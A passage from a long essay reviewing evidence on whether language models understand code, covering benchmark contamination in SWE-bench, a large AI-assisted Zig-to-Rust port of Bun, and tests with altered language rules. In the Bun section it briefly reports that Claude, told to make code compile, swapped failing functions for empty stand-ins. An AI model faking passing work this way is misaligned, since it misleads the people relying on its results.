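and no smaller set would do. A person who passes the keystone must therefore have the concept. A language model has potemkin understanding if it answers everything in S correctly but its interpretation is still not f*. That can happen only if its interpretation lies outside H, meaning that no person would misunderstand the concept in that way.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked afterwards, it recognized that the word didn't rhyme.

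Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it then had to use it in three ways:

- It judged whether examples were real instances of the concept, and got about 27.5% wrong. The published failure rate is 55%, because the researchers doubled it so that guessing would score 100%.
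- It wrote examples of its own under extra conditions, and failed 40% of the time.
- It edited examples so that they did or did not fit the concept, and again failed 40% of the time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at writing and editing, failing 23% and 29% of the time, respectively. Qwen2-VL failed 62% and 52%. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates describe that generation.

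The models were also inconsistent. Mancoridis and colleagues asked them to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query which it was. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32% of the time. For o3-mini, a small reasoning model, the figure was 1.5%, so even then not every language model was this inconsistent.

The claim that people never show such gaps is the argument's weak point. The LessWrong forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students memorize definitions and pass exams without being able to apply what they learned. Some of the tasks would also be hard for people who do understand. In game theory, an outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. The models had to invent a three-by-three game with a specified number of such outcomes and no repeated payoffs. Many economics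 students could recite the definition and still get that wrong on the first try. For psychological biases, the right answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists about a Reddit post, and reasonable people could disagree with it.

To check whether a definition alone is too easy a test, Mancoridis and colleagues also required correct answers to some of the questions about examples. Models that passed these were only modestly more likely to succeed on further questions. But the researchers didn't give the tasks to people, which would have been the obvious way to settle the matter. The LessWrong post includes a guess that people would fail less often than the models, whose failure rate it puts at 20 to 30%. That range comes from halving all three published rates, but only the first had been doubled, so the models' actual failure rates for writing and editing were twice the post's figures.

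So it is false that no person could combine right and wrong answers in this way. It is plausible that the gap was wider in these models, but no one has measured it. A wide gap would fit more than one account of what the models had learned. A defender of the interpolation view could point out that definitions are common in training text and made-to-order examples are rare. Beckmann and Queloz could say that one mechanism recalls the definition and others apply it.

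### What each position predicts

Experiments can help decide between the positions only where the positions predict different results. People who hold these positions have seldom made predictions about the questions below, so most entries follow from what they say about how models work. Bender's position predicts little, since she would not take even flawless performance as a sign of intelligence. Among those who think understanding comes in kinds and degrees, Beckmann and Queloz expect more success with maps than Mitchell does. Gupta and Pruthi, who also hold this view, think even a perfect map would leave open whether a model understands.

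| Question | Form without meaning | Interpolation | Abstraction | Kinds and degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does competence survive on unseen programs? | Predicts nothing | Only if the programs resemble training code | Yes, if they are no harder than familiar ones | Where the model has a general procedure, but the view does not say in advance where that is |
| Does it survive a change of rules? | Predicts nothing | No; the model falls back on habitual answers | Mostly, if the prompt states the new rule | Sometimes; habit can outweigh a rule the model has |
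| Can a model build a map it was never given? | Predicts nothing; a correct map would only be more form | Only if the layout is like familiar ones | Yes, including routes that nobody took | For some places, with errors a person would not make |
| Does the network hold such a map? | No; the "stochastic parrots" paper denied any model of the world | Predicts nothing; stored patterns could include one | Yes, though those who judge only by behaviour predict nothing | Yes for some tasks |
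| Is that map coherent and used? | Predicts nothing beyond denying that there is a map | Any map breaks down away from familiar cases | Yes, and changing it changes the output | Used, but pieced together and possibly inconsistent |

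## Editing programs that were not in the training data

If language models only interpolate, they should do badly on programs unlike any in their training data. Asking a model to edit such a program tests this better than asking it to write a new one. Someone who asks for a booking system will probably accept any design that works, so the model can use the one most common in its training data. When it edits a program, it has to work within a structure that somebody else chose. It must find every part that the change affects, follow the data from one part to the next, and leave the rest working as before.

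### A small example

Suppose people carry jars across a toll bridge. The toll is one coin for each unit of a jar's weight, which the program calls "plonk", except that the heaviest jar crosses free. This invented Python program lists the jars and works out the toll:

```python
def wim(jars):
    return sorted(jars, key=lambda j: j["plonk"])

def roster(jars):
    names = [j["name"] for j in wim(jars)]
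    return ", ".join(names) + " (lightest: " + names[0] + ")"

def toll(jars):
    free = wim(jars)[-1]
    return sum(j["plonk"] for j in jars) - free["plonk"]
```

The function `wim`, whose name means nothing, sorts the jars from lightest to heaviest. In Python, `[0]` picks the first item in a list and `[-1]` picks the last, so `roster` labels the first jar the lightest and `toll` charges for the weight of every jar except the last. If jars Ash, Bo and Cy weigh 2, 5 and 9, the roster is "Ash, Bo, Cy (lightest: Ash)" and the toll is 16 − 9 = 7.

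A user now asks for the roster to run from heaviest to lightest. A correct edit changes two lines, both inside `roster`:

```python
    names = [j["name"] for j in reversed(wim(jars))]
    return ", ".join(names) + " (lightest: " + names[-1] + ")"
```

The roster becomes "Cy, Bo, Ash (lightest: Ash)" and the toll is still 7.

A more obvious edit is to make `wim` itself sort the other way, by adding the standard option `reverse=True`, and to change `names[0]` to `names[-1]` as before. The roster comes out the same. But `toll`, a function the user never mentioned, also uses `wim`, and an unedited line in it still lets the last jar in the list cross free. That jar is now Ash, the lightest, so the toll wrongly doubles to 14.

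Python programmers often use `reverse=True` to sort in descending order, so a model that completes familiar patterns would tend to write it here. To avoid this mistake, a model must use the fact that `toll` depends on the order of the list, which it can find only in this program. Arjun Guha gives a real example of a familiar pattern causing errors in the talk *How Language Models Model Programming Languages and How Programmers Model Language Models*. One standard coding problem counts "y" as a vowel only at the end of a word, but many models used the ordinary definition.

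Editing code is in some ways easier than writing it. The existing code supplies names and a style to copy, and the change may be only a few lines long. Edits are also common in training data, because GitHub, a site where programmers share code, records each change with a short description. Many of those changes must have altered the code that calls a shared function without altering the function itself. One correct edit is therefore weak evidence of understanding, since the model may be repeating a common kind of edit. That explanation becomes less convincing if the model succeeds on many programs whose parts depend on each other in different ways.

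### Problems written by hand

Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can It Edit?*, found that 831 of 4,188 chatbot conversations containing code included a request to change it. They built CanItEdit to test how well models handle such requests, and did not present it as a test of understanding. To make the problems more likely to be new to the models, eight experienced Python programmers wrote 105 of them by hand instead of collecting them from GitHub, where models might have trained on them.

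Each problem pairs a program with a set of tests that the model does not see. The programs average about 43 lines. The team checked that the intended edit passed all the tests, that the original program failed at least one, and that the tests ran every line of code. A third of the problems require a bug fix, a third require an improvement to an existing feature, and a third require a new feature.

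In one problem, a class represents C4, the group of four quarter-turn rotations, and the model has to change it to represent C8. Replacing 4 with 8 corrects the name and the size but not the list of rotations (0, π/2, π, 3π/2), which contains no 4. The model has to work out that there are now eight rotations, each π/4 from the next, though this mathematics is in textbooks even if the program was new.

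Every problem had a detailed instruction and a short one, which the researchers called "lazy", written like a typical user's request. GPT-4 got 63.33% of its edits right with the detailed instructions and 51.95% with the lazy ones. GPT-3.5 scored 48.14% and 42.71%. The best open model, which Cassano and colleagues had trained further on edits from GitHub, scored 55.90% and 42.33%. Since the programs and tests were the same for both versions, GPT-4's 11-point drop suggests that some of its failures came from misjudging what the user wanted rather than from failing to follow the code.

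*SelfCodeAlign* (2024) reports CanItEdit scores for five small open models by type of edit. All five did best on adding new features. CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat had the largest gap, scoring 46.6% on new features, 38.1% on bug fixes and 35.1% on improvements. Adding a feature is the edit most like writing code from scratch, so we would expect this result if tracing existing code was the hard part. However, nobody had matched the three types for difficulty.

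These scores are for models from 2023 and 2024. CanItEdit would be less informative about a current model, because its problems have been public since 2023 and may be in the model's training data.

### SWE-bench and remembered fixes

The standard test of editing is now SWE-bench (SWE stands for software engineering), which appeared in 2023 and contains 2,294 problems from real projects. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or request posted on GitHub). The model receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before programmers resolved the issue. It usually works as an agent, meaning it can search files, run commands and revise its changes.

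As OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a solution to a SWE-bench problem has to pass two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the original code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and after a correct fix, so it catches damage to other parts of the program. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 that seemed fair, which it named SWE-bench Verified.

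All the problems in SWE-bench come from 12 open-source Python projects, and the fixes were on the public web before current models were trained. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested whether models had learned these fixes. They gave each model the project's name and the text of the issue, without any of the code, and asked which file needed changing. The projects had about 760 Python files on average, yet the best model named the right file for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. On issues from seven projects outside SWE-bench, the best result was 53%. Those projects included NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are so widely used that the models had probably trained on their code too.

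A model can answer correctly without remembering the fix. One of the issues reports an error in `RidgeClassifierCV`, part of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and includes a line of code that imports `linear_model`, so anyone who knew the library would look among its linear models. The 53% score on projects outside the test shows how well a model can do with this kind of knowledge. The extra 23 points on the test suggest that the model remembers some fixes, though the outside issues may also have been harder to locate in the code.

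Liang and colleagues also deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. On SWE-bench problems, up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the models' versions matched the real code word for word, compared with at most 18% on other tests.

A model that remembers the fix can produce the right edit without tracing how the program works. Remembering only the project is different, because a programmer who has worked on a project for years also knows where everything is, and people consider that expertise.

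In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI found that models had memorized fixes for some problems in SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, with 15 turns for each and freedom to change its approach. All three models reproduced fixes or exact wording from some of the problems. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash gave the fix, including the line numbers, when the only information about the problem in the prompt was its identification code.

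Another case suggests that a model can use a remembered fix while solving a problem, which reciting the fix on request does not show. The hidden tests for one problem in Django, a toolkit for building websites, require a setting called `edit_only`, which is not explicitly requested in the issue. While working on the problem, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added such a setting around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI identified 31 problems that GPT-5.2 had solved although they should have been almost impossible.

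Some of the problems should have been almost impossible to solve because their tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

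About 82 of the 500 problems (16%) have these flaws, so a programmer who had never seen the fixes would struggle to score much above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. At that level, further gains may depend more on remembering the tests' hidden requirements than on editing well. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed".

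In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised software projects to estimate how much of a typical score comes from familiarity with them. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code around each bug without changing its behavior or fixing the bug. They tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise lowered the share of problems solved by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The models also took more steps, and they spent more than 80% of the extra steps exploring the project.

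The same disguise did not lower scores on problems from after the models' release. If it had simply made the code harder to understand, it should have lowered those scores too. The drop on SWE-bench Verified is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much familiarity had added to the score. The drop was substantial, but the models could still fix bugs in disguised projects when the fixes were not in their training data. The newer problems came from a single batch, released in March 2026, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

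### Newer problems and private code

Chen and colleagues took their batch from SWE-rebench, which, like SWE-bench Live, keeps adding recent issues so that each model can be tested on problems from after its release. This is the most direct way to avoid contamination, but each new model needs newer issues. Chen and colleagues also point out that such collections are small and cover a limited range of issues. And a recent date guarantees only that the particular fix is new. Programmers keep making the same kinds of mistake, so a new bug may closely resemble thousands of old ones.

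Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro selects code that companies are less likely to have trained on, rather than selecting problems by date. Its public part uses projects with restrictive licences, which discourage companies from training on the code, and another part uses private code. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), models that had scored about 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored only about 23% on the public part of Pro. The whole drop can't be attributed to contamination, because Pro's problems were also designed to be longer and more demanding.

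In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When it questioned models about the Pro problems, it found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 broken problems, while engineers who reviewed the same candidates counted 249.

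The engineers judged 482 problems sound. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed 587 problems, including at least 105 that the engineers considered broken. Some of these have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Others require details that the instructions omit, so the model may have guessed from the project's conventions or remembered the answer.

The improvement was still large. Even if the best model passed all 249 broken problems, it must also have passed at least 338 of the other 482, or 70%. At the start of the eight months, the best model passed 170 problems in total, so it passed at most 35% of those 482. Flawed problems can't explain that rise. Contamination might explain some of it, because the fixes are public and models could have been trained on them despite a restrictive licence. The February check also came too early to cover the newest models.

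Guha, who helped create CanItEdit, says about 10% of the problems in an older set of coding tests are also faulty. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write problems specifically for testing models, and says it will invest in tests whose contents stay private. This amounts to CanItEdit's method with the answers kept secret. Secrecy protects a test from contamination but prevents outsiders from finding the kinds of flaws that these audits found.

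### The port of Bun

A much larger project avoids some of these problems because it produced a program that had not existed before. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript and TypeScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, began writing it in 2021 in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it into another language, Rust. The model translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

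Sumner has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. Part of his account has outside support. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found convincing evidence that it was running on the Rust version of Bun, as Sumner had claimed.

The model could not have copied the translation, since no Rust version of Bun existed. But Bun's Zig code is public, and the model had probably trained on it. The original also serves as a guide for almost every line of a translation, and Sumner wanted the new code to follow the old as closely as possible. A system could therefore do much of the work by matching patterns in one language to patterns in the other.

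Memory management was the main exception. A program has to release each piece of memory when it has finished with it. Zig programmers write the instructions to do this themselves. Rust releases memory automatically, but the code has to make clear which part of the program owns each piece and how long it must last. The Zig code often lacked this information. Before the translation began, Sumner had Claude trace every field of every data structure through the program and work out how long each one had to last. The toll example required the same kind of tracing, but this program had half a million lines.

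Claude had a lot of help. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* emphasizes the preparation, including three hours Sumner spent with Claude working out how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. For example, when he asked Claude to make the code compile, it replaced some functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He fixed this by giving the reviewers a stricter rule.

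The reviewers were also Claude. One session wrote each piece of code, and at least two separate sessions looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer caught new code that passed a piece of memory to a library and then released it immediately, although the library would need it later. The same model could recognize a mistake it had just made, which suggests that the mistake did not come from a lack of the relevant knowledge.

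Sumner also had an unusually good set of tests. They were written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version just as they had the Zig one, and a full run made more than a million checks. Willison calls the tests a crucial factor in the rewrite. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23. By the time Sumner accepted the new version, every test passed on all six kinds of system he used, and he had not removed or skipped any.

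Claude must often have worked out why a test failed, rather than just trying changes until the tests passed. A failed test shows that something is wrong and perhaps where the program stopped, but not how to fix it, and random changes to a program this size would almost never fix one fault without causing others. Sumner's account does not show how often Claude worked out the cause, because he did not try the port without the tests or the reviewers, or with a weaker model.

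Sumner lists 19 known regressions that got through, where something that worked in the Zig version no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. In one case, the Zig code used an assertion whose check also added a file to a list of things to reload. Zig always runs the check. Claude translated it with Rust's `debug_assert!`, which looks equivalent but is removed from the version that users receive. In that version, the file was never added to the list, and reloading sometimes failed. The developers' own version kept the check and worked correctly.

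The interpolation view predicts this kind of error, since the code has the right form but the wrong meaning. But human programmers make it too, and 19 known regressions come to about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. Tests and reviewers had already removed many other mistakes, so the low rate reflects the whole process and is weaker evidence of how often Claude got a translation right the first time.

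### Which versions of interpolation survive

A model could not have retrieved the Rust version of Bun from its training data, or the fix for a bug that nobody had reported when training ended. Lookup therefore cannot explain all of the code edits that models make, although the SWE-bench audits show that it explains some of their successes.

Chollet's account is harder to rule out. He could say that models have stored a general routine for editing, such as finding every use of a function before changing it, and that they apply this routine to whatever code they receive. This would explain success on the toll program. But a routine that works regardless of the functions' names or the program's purpose is already an abstraction. If Chollet accepted that models have such routines, he would disagree with his opponents mainly about how widely the routines apply.

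Agents can also succeed without predicting the effects of an edit. A model working on the toll program could make the obvious change, run the program, see that the toll had gone from 7 to 14 and try something else. It would need to know that the toll was worth checking, but it would not have to trace the dependency beforehand. SWE-bench and the Bun port both allowed this kind of trial and error. CanItEdit required the model to produce each edit without running anything, so its scores are better evidence of what a model can work out from the code alone, though they are also the oldest.

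This evidence is also limited because all the code was in ordinary programming languages. Even the disguised projects changed only names, order and style, not the rules of Python. A model that had learned those rules only as habits could still have used them correctly.

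## Changing the names and rules of a programming language

To tell whether a model has learned the rules of Python or only Python habits, researchers change how a program looks without changing what it does, or change what it does without changing how it looks. The simplest way to do the former is to rename something:

```python
def total(jars):
    return sum(jars)

def compute_max(jars):
    return sum(jars)
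```

Both functions add up a list of numbers, but the second one's name suggests that it finds the largest. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tested misleading names like this. If a model predicts that `compute_max([2, 5, 9])` returns 9 instead of 16, it is relying on the name rather than the code.

A programmer can instead change what the code means by swapping the names of two built-in functions. In ordinary Python, `len` gives the length of a value and `print` displays the value.

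```python
len, print = print, len
len(print("plonk"))
```

After the first line, `print` returns the length and `len` displays it, so the second line displays 5. The usual way to write this, `print(len("plonk"))`, would now display "plonk" and then stop with an error. A model that still writes the usual version is repeating a common pattern from its training data.

### Swapped names

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built a test from 1,000 Python functions on GitHub. Each function came with a short description and used at least two built-in functions. The researchers put a line at the top that swapped two of those built-in names, then prepared two versions of the code to follow. One was the original code, which was now wrong, and the other was the same code with the two names exchanged to match the swap. A model passed if

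P(corrected code | swap and description) > P(original code | swap and description).

Every model failed on every function. The models included several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, and in both families the larger models tended to favour the wrong code more strongly. Size made little difference among models trained mainly on code.

A larger model matches its training text more closely, and that text contains `print(len(x))` far more often than a line that swaps the two names. So it is not surprising that size strengthened the habit. But this test measures which code a model rates as more likely, and a model might still be able to work out the right answer if asked.

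The researchers showed some chat models both versions and told them to choose the correct one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and two Claude models managed 10% to 18%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so GPT-4 was drawn to the familiar version, not just confused by the swap. In a few conversations, GPT-4 could not continue the code correctly even when the researchers gave it hints.

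Miceli-Barone and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not be enough to give them an abstract understanding of code. Their results support this for the models they tested, but developers have since changed both the size of their models and how they train them.

### Predicting what a function returns

A failure under changed rules means little if the model can't follow the normal rules either. *CRUXEval* (2024) tests this with 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. A language model generated them, and according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the researchers then removed any that needed difficult arithmetic or many steps. A programmer at undergraduate level should be able to work through the rest mentally, as *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Here is an invented function of a similar kind:

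```python
def f(s):
    return s[1:] + s[0]
```

The function `f` moves the first letter of a word to the end. In one task, the model has to predict that `f("jars")` returns "arsj". In the other, the model gets "arsj" and has to find an input that produces it.

The best open models of early 2024 got 44% of the outputs and 47% of the inputs right, although they had trained on huge amounts of Python. They could write useful programs, but more than half the time they gave the wrong output for a few lines of code. This is a serious problem for the view that they had learned how Python works, though they may have learned parts of it.

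*CRUXEval-X* (2024) translates the functions into other programming languages, which changes how they look but not what they do. GPT-4o scored 77.6% in JavaScript and between 71% and 78% in several other languages. Its ability to follow code evidently did not depend on the appearance of one language, though all of these languages are widely used.

### Python that counts from 1

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that list positions start at 1 instead of 0. They used it in one of 11 counterfactual tasks, which change a rule of a familiar task so that the usual answer becomes wrong.

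A model could fail such a task because it had missed the instruction, so Wu and colleagues also gave it much simpler problems as a check. One asked for the result of `print("qrstu"[4])`, which is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. GPT-3.5 got only 25.9% of these right even when it reasoned step by step, so its failures on longer programs may only show that it never took in the new rule. GPT-4 did much better on the check:

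| Task given to GPT-4 | Python | ThonPy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple check, answering directly | 95.3% | 78.1% |
| Simple check, reasoning step by step | 99.7% | 90.9% |
| Predicting a program's result, answering directly | 58.4% | 18.6% |
| Predicting a program's result, reasoning step by step | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Writing programs, all 164 problems | 87.4% | 68.2% |
| Writing programs, 53 problems where the standard solution fails in ThonPy | 82.5% | 40.5% |

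The 68.2% makes GPT-4 look better than it was, because many programs work in both languages. A function that adds up a list, for example, may never refer to a position in it. On the 53 problems where the standard solution fails, GPT-4's accuracy halved. But it still solved 40.5% of them, which it could not have done by repeating the standard solution.

GPT-4 also could not have relied on a simple trick, such as subtracting 1 from every number in square brackets, because Python uses square brackets to look up dictionary entries too. In a dictionary, `ages[1]` means the entry labelled 1, and ThonPy leaves this unchanged, so GPT-4 had to work out what each pair of brackets was for.

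The drop in predicting results is harder to interpret. GPT-4's score in ThonPy was about a third of its score in Python, but this need not mean that it abandoned the new rule whenever a program got longer. Suppose it handled each position correctly 90.9% of the time, as in the simple check, and that its mistakes were independent. The chance of getting through 11 positions without a mistake would be

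0.909¹¹ ≈ 0.35.

A loop over a short list can easily use 11 positions. So GPT-4 may have applied the rule most of the time but reverted to the usual one often enough to make most answers wrong. Memorized solutions could also have widened the gap, because the programming problems came from HumanEval, a test that had been public since 2021.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in arithmetic. In base 9, the digits go from 0 to 8 and nine is written 10. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. It scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which are further from base 10 but are used by programmers. Familiarity therefore mattered more than similarity, as it did when GPT-4 decoded common and rare ciphers.

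After 16 worked examples, however, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%. So few examples probably would not have helped so much unless GPT-4 already had some method of addition that it could adapt. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and that models that did better under the normal rules usually did better under the changed ones too.

### Swapped operators and unfamiliar symbols

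In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eleven newer models a stricter version of this test. They wrote formal rules for a small version of C, gave the models these rules and a program, and asked for the final values of the program's variables.

They then changed the rules in two ways. In one version, they swapped the meanings of pairs of operators, so that + subtracted, − added and < meant "greater than". If x was 7, then x + 2 was 5. In the other, they replaced the operators and keywords with letters from Caucasian Albanian, a script few people have ever seen. The models could learn what these letters meant only from the rules they had been given.

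Most of the models could read the formal rules, matching them almost perfectly with plain English descriptions in a multiple-choice test. The table shows the share of final results that some of the models predicted correctly for 162 short programs.

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, answering directly | 26% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step | 78% | 2% | 38% |
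| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Step-by-step reasoning tripled GPT-4o-mini's score when operators kept their usual meanings and raised it from 8% to 38% with unfamiliar symbols, but did not help with swapped operators. So GPT-4o-mini could apply rules it had just been given, but not when they contradicted what it already associated with a symbol. The unfamiliar symbols may also have caused trouble because models split each of them into several tokens. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) points out this problem and uses single-token symbols instead.

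The other models in the table are reasoning models, and all of them did far better with swapped operators. Their training to reason seems to explain the improvement, which making models larger did not produce. QwQ has 32 billion parameters, the same as Qwen2.5-Instruct 32B, which scored 8% with swapped operators even when it reasoned step by step.

But QwQ's success depended on how the rules were written. Thimmaiah and colleagues also wrote the same rules in another standard notation, which breaks each operation into smaller steps. With those rules, QwQ still scored 98% when the operators had their usual meanings, but its score with swapped operators fell from 71% to 7%. The 98% is poor evidence that QwQ was using the rules, because it had scored 93% on the ordinary programs without any.

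Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% with swapped operators in one notation and 98% in the other. This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only follow the usual meaning of a symbol. But these programs were short, typically 19 lines. Thimmaiah and colleagues also used randomly generated programs, typically about 800 lines long and full of nested conditions. Gemini scored 69% on these with the usual meanings and 26% or 39% with swapped operators, depending on the notation.

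The habit of using the operators' usual meanings evidently returned when there was more to keep track of. In another task, however, swapping the operators did not lower Gemini's scores. Gemini had to list every rule it applied and every intermediate result, this time for the short programs. The list was so long that even with the usual meanings, Gemini got all of it right only 25% or 32% of the time.

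### Misleading names in a newer model

When researchers change a program's appearance, they expect a model's answers to stay the same. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) reviews such tests and describes many ways to rename variables and functions or alter comments. Chen, Yang and colleagues used disguised software projects to test models, which coped with unfamiliar names in problems from after the models' release. A misleading name is a harder test because it suggests the wrong answer.

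*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) is a case study of Claude Opus 4.6. One program was a physics simulation with misleading names, such as "attraction" for a force that pushed things apart. When the code was readable, Claude noticed the mistake by following the plus and minus signs in the calculation. In another program, the names of two kinds of object were swapped, and Claude noticed this from how the code used the objects.

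The results were different when someone had deliberately made the code hard to read and asked Claude to restore it. In a 130-line program, Claude kept every wrong name. In further tests, it even kept "combustion" as the name for repulsion, although the program had nothing to do with combustion. It did correct names that suggested malware.

This could mean that Claude trusted names when the code was hard to follow. It could also have kept a name while understanding the calculation, just as someone restoring a damaged document might copy an odd word because they thought it was in the original. Settling this would require asking Claude what the program does, for instance whether two objects move together or apart. The study also covers only a few programs, so it provides little evidence of how often such mistakes happen.

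### Rare and esoteric languages

Some programming languages are rare in training data because hardly anyone uses them. Esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles, are an extreme case. Here is how one of them, Brainfuck, adds 2 and 3:

```
++>+++[<+>-]
```

Brainfuck stores numbers in a row of cells and has only eight commands. The program puts 2 in the first cell, then moves right and puts 3 in the second. The loop in brackets then adds 1 to the first cell and subtracts 1 from the second on each pass. It stops when the second cell reaches 0, which leaves 5 in the first.

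*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 programming problems to solve in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the highest score was 11.2%, although every prompt included documentation for the language. GPT-5.4 got that score in Befunge, where programs run in different directions across a grid. No model solved any of the 60 harder problems in any esoteric language.

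Running the code helped, but not much. GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% of the Befunge problems from the documentation alone, and 8.8% after seeing three example programs. It reached 11.2% when it could see what its programs did and revise them up to five times. In Brainfuck, the same help raised its score from 2.5% to 6.2%. A model can learn from feedback that its program is wrong, but it still has to work out how to express the solution in the language.

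The gap between 100% and 11.2% does not measure how much the models depend on familiar code. Sharma and Chopra attribute it to unfamiliarity, but the less familiar languages are also difficult by design, and a person who knew Python would struggle with them too. The number of public projects does not predict the scores very well either. Sharma and Chopra found 2,028 projects labelled Brainfuck on GitHub, 125 labelled Whitespace and 86 labelled Befunge, but models did better in Befunge than in Brainfuck and solved nothing in Whitespace.

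The kinds of mistakes are more informative. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge programs often ran but gave wrong answers. The model typically recognized a suitable method but made a mistake carrying it out, such as moving to the wrong cell. Most of its Whitespace programs did not run at all, often because the model had included visible characters. Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count as code in Whitespace. This rule is simple and was in the documentation, so the difficulty of the problems does not explain why the model broke it.

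Models have much less trouble with ordinary languages that are just less common. In the talk quoted earlier, Guha said that GPT-5 Mini solved 72% of a set of short problems in OCaml, a language with far less training data than Python.

Guha also studied how a small open model separates a problem from the language of its solution. He gave the model the same problems with instructions to use either Python or OCaml, and computed the average difference between its activations under the two instructions. When he added this difference to the activations for a prompt that named no language, the model wrote OCaml instead of Python. The same change worked across different problems, which suggests that the model's representation of the language is partly separate from its representation of the task. Guha did not use this result to show that the model understood the task, and the model's OCaml programs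 were often wrong.

### How people cope with changed rules

People also make mistakes when a familiar rule changes. In the Stroop task, a standard psychology experiment, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. They take longer when the word "red" appears in blue ink, because reading the word is a habit. Misleading names can confuse programmers in a similar way. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) describes how such names can give a reader the wrong idea of what code does and lead to confident mistakes.

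A lower score under changed rules does not by itself show that a model lacks understanding. Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, rank answering questions about altered algorithms highest of five levels of understanding, above running an algorithm, writing it as code or explaining it. They gave students and GPT models the same questions, and did not expect even the students to do as well at the higher levels as at the lower ones.

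Wu and colleagues hypothesize, without data from people, that people might do worse under changed rules if they had to hurry, but not necessarily if they had plenty of time to reason and check their work. Mitchell and Lewis's experiment gives this hypothesis some support, because people did about as well with a reordered alphabet as with the normal one.

Letting a language model write out its reasoning is the closest equivalent to giving a person more time. GPT-4 gained little from this when it predicted results in ThonPy, so lack of time is a poor explanation for that failure. It is a more plausible explanation for the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which followed swapped operators almost perfectly in short programs but faltered in very long ones. Most people would probably also make mistakes if they had to trace 800 lines of code with plus and minus swapped.

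## Reconstructing the map of a text adventure from a play log

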